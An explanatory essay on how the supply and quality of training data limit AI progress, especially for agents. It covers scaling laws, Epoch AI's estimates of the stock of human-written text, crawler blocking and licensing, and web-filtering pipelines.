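# Data Supply and Data Quality as Limits on AI Progress, Especially for Agents

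## The kinds of data that AI systems and agents use

Modern AI systems get their abilities from data. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, starts as a very large set of random numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model can continue a text, answer a question or carry out a job. The amount and content of the training data therefore limit what the model can do. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. It also depends on the data it reads while it works, such as files, messages and databases that were not part of its training.

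Fixing a bug is a typical task for an agent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, describes an example. A program attempts a scoring job up to three times. The second and third attempts succeed, but the program ends with an error message saying it failed after three attempts. A user pastes in the message, points the agent to a section of code and the program's logs, and asks for a fix. A model that can handle this request has been trained in several stages, each on different data.

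### From text to a working agent

Developers rarely disclose what they train their models on, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the data behind a family of six models, stage by stage. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a word or piece of a word, and developers measure training text in tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because each token serves as the correct answer when the model predicts what follows the tokens before it. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. People wrote much of this for other people to read,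 but other models also wrote a great deal of it. The team's pretraining text includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data (training data that a model or program produced), among them worked solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems.

A model can learn programming languages and the common mistakes in retry loops from pretraining data, but that data includes very little record of people working. Pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a published recipe for coding agents. A software repository preserves the code before and after a change, and often the discussion around it, but not the searches and failed attempts in between.

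Many developers now fill this gap with a middle stage of training. For K2-Horizon, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens. The K2 Team collected pull requests (proposed code changes and the discussion of them) from the code-sharing site GitHub. One model rewrote each human-written change as an assignment, and another attempted the assignments in a sealed-off copy of the code, producing 2.3 million records of agents at work. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar but smaller stage at NVIDIA, which used 65.4 billion tokens of repositories, commit histories, build logs and agent records. The model's first-attempt success rate on DeepSWE, a test of long software jobs, rose from 6.4% to 10.4%. But the stage also badly damaged the model's handling of very long inputs, which took another 9 billion tokens of training to restore.

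Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and act, using two kinds of data. The first is demonstrations, which are examples of good work. The model learns from them much as it learned from text, by predicting what comes next. The second is tasks for reinforcement learning (RL), which has the model attempt them itself and adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The K2 Team used RL to train five specialist versions of its largest model, in areas such as search and office work, then merged them into one and finally trained it on demonstrations aimed at its remaining weaknesses.

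RL has a vocabulary of its own. In the case of the bug, its main terms come out as follows:

- The environment is the simulated or real setting in which the agent acts during training, with its tools, files and applications. Here it is a copy of the repository as it stood before anyone fixed the bug, with a command line and a file editor.
- The task is an instruction for the agent to carry out in that environment, together with a grader. The instruction here is the user's complaint.
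- The grader is the test, program or model that scores an attempt. For a bug it is usually a set of software tests that fail on the original code and pass once the code is right.
- The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with every action and result: each file the agent opened, each command it ran and what came back, and the final edit.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, found that some use "environment" for a single container holding one task and others for a whole collection. They report that the builders of environments include specialised start-ups, older data vendors that used to sell human labelling, the AI developers' own staff, and software companies that know their own products. Developers also reuse successful trajectories from RL as demonstrations in other stages of training.

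Cursor's report puts the whole process into notation. The agent receives a prompt x, takes actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and gets back responses y₁, y₂ and so on from its tools. It draws each action from a probability distribution

π_θ(aₜ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. RL changes θ so that the actions in high-scoring trajectories become more probable.

When the finished agent is in use, θ normally stays fixed and only x and the y's are new. They are the agent's operational data: the records, documents and tool results it reads. The company's staff and software produce these in the course of ordinary business, and they can be untidy. In Cursor's example, the logs also contain unrelated warnings. The actual cause was in a build tool, which had translated one line of the program so that an old error carried over from one attempt to the next. An agent has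 to compare the logs with the code to discover this.

### The basic scaling law

For pretraining, developers can estimate in advance how much a given amount of text will help. They measure a model by its loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

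L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, a and b are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the words before it never fully determine the next word of a text. A/N^a is the loss added because the model is too small to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^b is the loss added because it is trained on a finite amount of text. The formula is often called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the group trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions.

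The original constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla this works out as

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

Doubling the text would cut the last term to 0.0583 and the loss to about 1.957. Unlimited text would lower the loss only to 1.899, because the penalty for the model's size would remain. The constants are specific to one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so nobody can simply put K2-Horizon's figures into the same equation.

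Parameters and text both cost computation. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates the computation needed to train a language model. To process one token, a model with N parameters performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, for a total of about 6N per token. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore needed about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

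With C fixed, a larger model must be trained on less text. The best split is where one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens, that is, where a·A/N^a equals b·B/D^b. For Chinchilla both sides come to 0.028, so it was close to the optimum. The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). The two exponents, a and b, are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out, so the ratio stays at around 20 tokens per parameter. A hundredfold increase in compute is therefore best spent on a model about ten times as large, trained on about ten times as much text.

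In practice, developers use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers deliberately overtrain smaller models because they are cheap to run, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The K2 Team trained a model of 32 billion parameters on 22 trillion tokens, nearly 700 per parameter.

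The law also assumes that every token is new to the model. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the data term for training that makes a single pass over the text. In a single pass, each token adds new evidence about the language, and the training loss fairly measures performance on unseen text because the model has not yet trained on the passage. A second epoch (one full pass of training over a dataset) makes both untrue. The model may partly memorize the text, so its loss on that text can fall without any gain on other text, while D keeps rising as if the repeated tokens were new. Chinchilla's training followed the assumption only roughly, since it went over Wikipedia 3.4 times and used about an eighth of the available GitHub code. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that good text is now scarce enough for repetition to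 be common.

### Three ways data can limit a system

AI developers may run short of training data. Lovelace and colleagues argue that training compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text, and the amount of text people have written is finite. Tasks for reinforcement learning (RL) can also run short. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice during RL, and under that policy a longer run needs more tasks.

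It is less clear how far a surplus of text can make up for a shortage of tasks. Cursor gave a smaller model three amounts of extra training on code, then put each version through the same RL run. The versions with lower loss on code earned higher rewards. However, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports that such measures, taken before post-training, did not reliably predict results after it. Three versions of one model are weak evidence, but they suggest that text and tasks are partial substitutes at best.

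A model can also learn the wrong thing from plentiful data. In all 2.3 million of the K2 Team's coding trajectories, the repository sat in a folder named /workspace. When the team tested the model on repositories kept elsewhere, it still looked for /workspace. Jobs that did not name the folder took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%. The team responded by varying the folder and adding a step in which the agent checks where it is. Scattered mistakes are much less harmful because more data dilutes them, which it cannot do for a fault that every example shares. The team deliberately kept unverified solutions in its pretraining text, reasoning that a slip such as 2 + 2 = 5 is one wrong token among thousands of right ones.

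Finally, the records an agent needs for a task may be missing or wrong. If Cursor's logs had left out the successful attempts or listed the wrong version of the build tool, a capable agent could have reasoned carefully and still proposed a useless fix.

More data of one kind does not fix a shortage of another kind, or faults in it, and the two formulas help explain why. As D grows, the term B/D^b shrinks towards zero and the model's predictions get closer to the best possible predictions for text like its training text. If that text always puts the code in /workspace, the best prediction is /workspace. This morning's log, however, is one of the y's. Training shapes θ, and no amount of older text contains an entry that the company's software wrote today, or one that it should have written but didn't.

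Good records help an agent only if it opens them. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained separate versions of an NVIDIA model on five sets of tasks and compared their attempts with the original's. The version trained on tool use more often found the data and the rules before acting. A version trained on company documents gained 8 points on AutomationBench, a test outside its training set, where it more often read the spreadsheets it was given. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in the result. Still, training can plausibly teach an agent to look things up. The K2 Team also trained its model to abstain when it lacks grounds for an answer. An agent with both habits will at least notice that a log entry is missing, but someone else still has to supply it.

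## How much human-written text exists and how much of it can be used

Developers need new text to lower a model's loss, but they can use only part of what people have written. The best-known estimate of the usable amount comes from the research group Epoch AI, which published a first version in 2022 (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, *Will we run out of data?*) and largely rewrote it two years later. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) summarises the new version, which puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If datasets keep growing as they have, a single training run will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

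### How Epoch AI estimated the stock

The calculation starts with the number of pages in Google's search index. To estimate it, Villalobos and colleagues measured how often words occur in a large sample of cleaned web pages, picked 100 words ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word occurs on one in a thousand sampled pages and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers train on, has about 75 billion distinct addresses.

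The next step converts pages to tokens. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The group's own simulation, which allows for uncertainty in the inputs, gives a median of 510 trillion.

The effective stock is this raw stock adjusted for quality and repetition. Developers discard most web text as too poor to train on, but they can train on the rest several times with little loss. The group estimates that this repetition increases the effective stock by a factor of 2 to 5. After both adjustments, the stock is about 300 trillion tokens. These figures imply that 12% to 29% of the raw text survives filtering.

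The page count is the weakest part of the estimate. It relies on result counts from Google's API, which are about twice those shown on Google's ordinary search page for the same words. The index may also favour English. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, compared with about 20% of web content in another survey. Correcting for that would multiply the estimate by at most 2.25.

The stock's growth rate is also unclear. Google's index has fluctuated around a stable size for a decade, even though the number of internet users has kept rising. The group suggests that old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, since studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. It also suggests that Google may hold its index to a fixed size. Because the error could be large in either direction, the interval spans a factor of ten.

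### The 2022 forecast and its revision

The first version separated out high-quality text, which it defined as text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for scientific papers or scrutiny by Wikipedia's editors. The group estimated the amount of text in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset. This gave about 9 trillion words. Under this method, the supply of books and papers limited the size of the whole dataset, however much web text was available.

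*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projects that, if past trends continue, training runs will exhaust high-quality text in mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. Low-quality text, such as ordinary posts by internet users, would last until about 2032 on one projection and 2040 on the other.

Two findings from 2023 led the group to revise this. Penedo and colleagues showed that web text can produce better models than curated books and papers if developers filter it carefully. Web text is far more plentiful, so this raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a model can go over the same text for several epochs without much harm, which was worth another factor of 2 to 5. The old estimate was about 10 trillion tokens, so the two findings together give

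10 trillion × 5 × (2 to 5) = 100 to 250 trillion tokens

which accounts for most of the change.

The first forecast's date, mid-2024, has passed, and developers have since disclosed training runs on more than three times the old estimate of high-quality text. The forecast failed because researchers learned to use text that it had classed as low quality. The second forecast could fail for the same reason, since the usable stock depends on training methods as well as on how much people write. The group was cautious about what its dates implied. In a 2022 poll, some of its members gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

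### When demand would reach the stock

The demand side of the forecast uses the compute formula C ≈ 6ND. If a developer trains on r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and

D = √(r × C / 6)

The amount of text a run needs therefore grows with the square root of compute. It also grows with the square root of r, which accounts for overtraining. The table shows the results for a run of 10²⁷ operations and the compute at which a run would need 300 trillion tokens.

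| Tokens per parameter | Parameters at 10²⁷ operations | Tokens needed at 10²⁷ operations | Operations at which a run needs 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 100 | 1.3 trillion | 129 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000 | 0.4 trillion | 408 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |

Villalobos and colleagues assumed the optimal ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. They projected training compute from its past growth and from limits on what developers could spend. They gave equal weight to the dataset sizes this implied and to an extrapolation of past dataset sizes. In the combined projection, the median year in which the largest dataset matches the stock of human-written text is 2028. They expected the stock to have grown to about 400 trillion tokens by then, and the largest training run to use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. A run at 1,000 tokens per parameter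 would need as much text with a fiftieth of that compute.

With fivefold overtraining, or 100 tokens per parameter, a run needs √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much text as a compute-optimal run with the same compute. Because datasets grow quickly, the stock would run out only about a year earlier, in 2027. Hundredfold overtraining needs ten times as much text and would have used up the stock in 2025.

To estimate how far developers would overtrain their models, the group modelled a company that maximises profit under a fixed compute budget. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so a model that generates three tokens for every token it trained on uses as much computation to run as it did to train. Beyond that point, making the model smaller and training it longer can save a lot of money. The most profitable amount of overtraining ranged from almost none to a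 hundredfold, depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality.

Developers overtrain small models much more than large ones. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at close to 100 times the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter version at about 11 times. The 2025 date assumed that developers would overtrain their largest models as much as their smallest, which is unlikely because the largest ones cost so much to train.

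Progress would not stop on the day a run used the whole stock, because developers could still make models larger. The scaling law shows how much this would help. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a model with 15 trillion parameters and 300 trillion training tokens has a loss of

L = 1.8172 + 0.0126 + 0.0106 ≈ 1.840

A larger model reduces only the middle term, so the loss cannot fall below 1.828. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the gain still available from larger models equals the gain from up to 100 times more compute if text were unlimited. Achieving it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. They expect that larger models could sustain progress for another three to six years, at a falling rate.

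### The datasets that developers disclose

Disclosed training sets are much smaller than 300 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion in 2024. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two new models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. Other training sets disclosed in 2026 are smaller. NVIDIA used 20 trillion tokens for Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. Two South Korean models used about 12 trillion and 8.2 trillion, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

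These totals are below the forecast path. Datasets would have to grow about 2.3-fold each year to get from about 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 400 trillion in 2028, which would put them at nearly 80 trillion in 2026. The largest disclosed datasets are about half that size and have hardly grown since 2025. Either growth has slowed, or the developers with the largest datasets do not disclose them.

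Relative to compute, however, developers use more text than the forecast assumed. Many recent models are sparse, which means that they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The larger DeepSeek model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion at a time, so its training took roughly

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute calls for 5.7 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used nearly six times as many. The ratio comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. If the largest runs follow DeepSeek's pattern, they will need 300 trillion tokens at much less compute than in the forecast.

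The totals also overstate how much human-written text developers have used. Some include synthetic text, as the K2 Team's does, and some count the same text more than once. The developers of Solar Open 2, for example, trained on 10 trillion tokens, then filtered the same corpus more strictly and trained on what remained for another trillion tokens.

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer can merge several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the tokenizers that the developers compared it to. A difference of 20% or so between two models' totals may therefore come only from their tokenizers.

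Developers usually disclose the size of a dataset but rarely its contents. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases from 17 families of open models. They found that 37 stated the amount of data, but only three gave an adequate breakdown by subject and only two by language. Later releases were often less open than earlier ones. For the first Llama model, Meta named its sources and the proportion of each, but its later reports gave only broad categories. DeepSeek's score in the audit fell from 6 to 3 out of 24 over successive releases. Its V4 report names no specific datasets or licensed sources, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

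Even less is public about closed models. OpenAI and Google did not report dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues guessed about 13 trillion tokens for each, based on an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations and a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same method gives 29 trillion. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* quotes Amazon's list of data types for its Nova models (licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available), but nobody can calculate from that list how much human text the company has left. Outsiders cannot tell how close the leading developers are to the limit, or whether they have already passed it and now rely on repeated and synthetic text.

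### Restrictions on crawlers

The Epoch AI estimate counts publicly visible text, but website owners increasingly object to the use of text from their sites. Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that automatically visit sites and copy what they find. An owner can add a file called robots.txt that names crawlers and lists the parts of the site they should not visit, but compliance is voluntary.

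The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI datasets, tracked robots.txt files across about 14,000 web domains. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), its paper on the results, examined C4, a widely used training set that Google researchers made from Common Crawl. Within about a year, site owners had closed off sources that supplied about 5% of all tokens in C4. Among its most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, often on sites whose robots.txt files contained no such restriction.

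Newer surveys count sites instead of tokens. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites in November 2026. Of the 6,368 with a readable robots.txt, 16.8% excluded GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 17.8% excluded CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl. Only 6.7% excluded OpenAI's search crawler.

Results depend heavily on how blocking is counted. AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot, because it counted 715 sites that refused access to their robots.txt file as blocking every crawler. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may treat such a refusal as no restriction. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published by Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, reports that nearly 40% of top sites are closed to AI crawlers that follow the rules.

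Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* (2026) shows that estimates of how many sites block AI training crawlers depend heavily on what counts as a block. In its US sample, 29.3% of sites excluded at least one of eight training crawlers, but only 9.0% excluded all eight. In Mexico, 20.2% excluded at least one, as did 13.2% in Canada. Atalaya AI is a small vendor, and its US sample is mostly popular .com sites from anywhere in the world.

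News publishers have gone further than most sites in blocking AI crawlers. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block them by default and admit only those they have approved. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the Journal also began to disallow bots by default in November 2026. Deck links the trend to bot traffic, which now rivals traffic from human readers. A default ban also covers new crawlers that a ban by name would miss.

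These restrictions have little effect on the forecast date. If text were spread evenly across sites, losing 18% of them would cut the stock from 300 trillion to about 246 trillion tokens. With demand growing 2.3-fold a year, that loss would bring the date forward by about three months. Even losing half the stock would bring it forward by only ten months.

Crawling bans probably reduce the quality of the available text more than the quantity, because the sites that ban crawlers include many of the best-maintained ones. A company that crawled a site before the ban still has its old copy, so the bans most affect newcomers and anyone who needs recent text.

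### Licences and copyright

Publishers that shut out crawlers can sell access instead. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, licensed its newspapers to OpenAI in May 2024, and the Journal valued the deal at more than $250 million over five years. Earlier that year, Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its content.

Most websites are too small to negotiate such deals. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a system for them called pay per crawl. The site owner sets a price per request, and a crawler that does not pay receives an error message instead of the page.

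The value of a licence depends partly on whether developers need one. In the United States, that depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of models on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors who sued had not shown that the training harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other circumstances.

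Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. These cases restricted how developers obtain books more than whether they may train on them. Buying and scanning a book costs far less than $3,000.

The settlement also gives a rough idea of what text could cost at scale. Villalobos and colleagues measured a sample of books that averaged about 587,000 characters, or 140,000 tokens. At that length, 500,000 books contain about 70 billion tokens, so the settlement comes to about two cents per token, and a trillion tokens would cost $21 billion. A payment for piracy is not a market price, but this estimate suggests that licences suit small, valuable collections better than the bulk of a pretraining set.

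Paying people to write new text would also be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Private text

Search engines can't index much of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps hold about the same amount.

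The estimate for messages starts from the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020. At 4.5 tokens per message, this is about 165 trillion tokens a year. The true figure may be higher, because the average message in the paper's sample had 5.66 words, or about 7 tokens at the paper's own rate of 0.8 words per token.

Adding both sources to a high estimate for the indexed web gives about 3 quadrillion tokens, but this would delay the exhaustion date by only about a year and a half, again because demand grows so quickly. Images and video would not help much more. The group counts an image or a second of video as equivalent to about 30 tokens of text, which makes the total stock of each roughly comparable to the text on the web.

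The group doubts that developers will use much private text. Training on private messages would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected it, and would probably lead to lawsuits. Much of the text is also short and casual. Competing companies own different parts of it, so no single training run could draw on the whole stock. Meta could in principle train on Facebook posts and Tencent on messages from its app WeChat, but neither has access to the other's data.

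### The shortage of Chinese-language text

A worldwide total hides large differences between languages. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese, according to W3Techs figures cited in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). In Common Crawl, Chinese makes up 5.2% and English 43.2%, according to Table.Media's *AI* (2024). The two sets of figures measure different things, since W3Techs surveys websites and counts each site once, however many pages it has.

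The two shares imply that the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens includes about 4 trillion or 16 trillion tokens of Chinese. DeepSeek used more than either amount for one model.

Part of the shortage exists because much of what people write in Chinese goes into apps instead of open websites. Stan reports that WeChat and the video app Douyin do not share their data with outside developers, so AI companies have to train on poorer sources. Chinese publishers have also begun to prohibit AI training on their work.

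Chinese companies have assembled some of the largest disclosed datasets despite the shortage of Chinese text. They train on text in many languages, and a model can learn mathematics or programming from English text and use it in Chinese. Facts about local law, regional history or a particular Chinese industry are harder to replace, because they may not be recorded in any other language.

The Chinese government treats the shortage as an infrastructure problem. In June 2026, its National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robots. Most of this is specialised industry data that companies and public bodies hold and have never put online. It would add little to the general text used for pretraining, but it could help agents that work in those industries.

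## Filtering text for quality

Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock implies that only 12% to 29% of web text survives filtering. That share can change because developers choose what to discard based on how they define quality.

In practice, text counts as high quality if training on it raises a model's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. This has little to do with how well the text is written. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment at Apple in which researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to a chosen target, kept the top tenth, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on those pages. With no selection, the model averaged 56.0 on ten benchmarks. Pages that resembled Wikipedia gave 55.9, and pages that resembled code from GitHub gave 52.3. Pages that resembled mathematics exercises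 gave 60.4, and pages that resembled questions from 39 other benchmarks gave 60.9.

A filter that raises scores on one set of tests can lower them on another. When the researchers selected pages specifically for the ten benchmarks, the model did best on those ten but averaged 44.2 on the other 39, compared with 46.3 with a widely used general filter.

### A filtering pipeline, step by step

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the whole pipeline behind a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between 2013 and the end of 2024. A web page's code also contains menus, buttons and advertisements, so a program first extracts the main text. This left 252.6 billion documents. The table shows what happened to them in the later steps, with shares calculated from Ai2's counts.

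| Step | What it removes | Loss among documents that reach the step | Share of the original documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Spam and adult sites | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Length rules | Very short and very long documents | 41% | 58.7% |
| Symbol rules | Documents with too many symbols or too few letters | 38% | 36.6% |
| Repetition rules | Documents that repeat themselves | 34% | 24.1% |
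| Line rules | Stock phrases such as "items in cart", and documents with little else | 12% | 21.3% |
| Language detection | Documents not in English | 11% | 18.8% |
| Sentence rules | Documents with many malformed sentences | 19% | 15.2% |
| Exact duplicates | Identical copies | 67% | 5.1% |
| Near-duplicates | Copies with small differences | 23% | 3.9% |
| Repeated passages | Headers, footers and other recurring text | 1% (and 14% of the text) | 3.8% |
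| Quality classifier and choice of topics | Low-scoring documents and surplus on some topics | 67% | 1.2% |

How much text each step removes depends on the order of the steps. Language detection is slow, so Ai2 ran it late, when few documents were left, and it removed only 11% of them. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), a similar English filter applied directly to raw Common Crawl text removed 72% of the tokens. Much of the foreign-language text in Ai2's collection had probably already failed earlier rules designed for English. Ai2 spent only about $11,300 on rented computing for all the steps from the blocklist to the sentence rules.

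To find exact duplicates, Ai2 calculated a short code from the text of each document and kept one document per code. Near-duplicates are harder, because nobody can compare billions of documents pair by pair. Ai2 used a method called MinHash. It splits each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and defines the similarity s of two documents as the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both. It then gives each document a list of numbers, calculated so that any one number matches between two documents with probability s. Ai2 arranged these in 26 groups of 11 and flagged two documents if all 11 numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of that is

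1 − (1 − s¹¹)²⁶

which is 90% for documents with a similarity of 0.8 but only 9% at 0.6. Ai2 checked the flagged documents directly and kept the most recent version of each.

MinHash misses pages that fill the same template with different values, such as salary calculators for each US state. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found clusters of hundreds of thousands of such pages in a similar pipeline at the Chinese company Meituan. Comparing documents by meaning as well as wording removed another 19% after MinHash. The pipeline kept 6.4 billion of 184.9 billion documents, or 3.5%, before the final selection. Ai2 kept 3.8% at the same point, although it applied the steps in a different order.

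Rules meant to remove junk can also remove valuable text. One common rule discards any document in which letters make up less than 80% of the characters. This catches garbled pages, but also pages full of formulas. Li and colleagues lowered the threshold to 26%, relaxed or dropped seven other rules, and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code. Their rules kept 87% of documents, while the standard set would have kept 33%. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), common rules for removing junk would discard 80% to 88% of the tokens in web pages on science, code and mathematics, or about 1.8 trillion tokens in that model's training data.

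Losing these pages to filtering may matter especially for agents, since Cursor's models did better in RL when they had a lower loss on code. A developer that uses standard filtering rules may be causing part of its own data shortage.

The last step is a quality classifier, a small model that gives each document a score. Ai2 trained one to tell examples of good text from ordinary web pages. The good examples were mostly answers to questions, taken from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and from conversations between people and chatbots. A high score therefore roughly means that a page reads like a helpful answer. The classifier uses little more than which words occur, because it has to process billions of documents. A more sophisticated classifier may not help. In the Apple experiments, a larger language model sorted documents more accurately than a simple classifier (82% against 75%),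 but training on the documents it selected did not produce a better model.

### How much better data has been worth

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that separated the effects of better data and better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public dataset and one published model recipe (the architecture and training procedure). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The first dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a classifier to predict which text will improve a model.

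Patel and Han trained small models on all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations for each. To see how the gains changed with scale, they also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, with at least three runs for each point. At every budget they varied the number of parameters and tokens to find the best split. They compared the datasets using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They could not use loss because some text is easier to predict than other text.

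They expressed each gain as a compute multiplier. If a model needs 10¹⁹ operations to reach a certain score when trained on an old dataset and 10¹⁸ when trained on a new one, the new dataset has a multiplier of 10. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of data improvements gave a multiplier of 12.0, and six years of model improvements gave 3.7. That is a gain of about 51% a year from data and 24% from models.

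The two gains looked mostly independent. Adding one number for the dataset and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. Measured in compute, the separate gains multiply to 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44 times, but moving from the 2019 recipe and dataset to those of 2025 gained only 57% a year, or about 15 times over six years. Either the gains overlap or the conversion from scores to compute overstates at least one of them.

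The result fits a suggestion in Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. But the largest budget in the experiment was about a millionth of what DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model, and Patel and Han give several reasons why the result may not hold at that scale:

- Small models have little capacity, so poor text crowds out useful text. Large models have room for both.
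- A strict filter leaves so little text that a large run would need dozens of epochs, which gives worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality. Overtraining makes this worse, because it requires even more tokens.
- Much model research has made large training runs possible at all, by keeping them stable and efficient. Small runs rarely break, so the experiment gives this work almost no credit.

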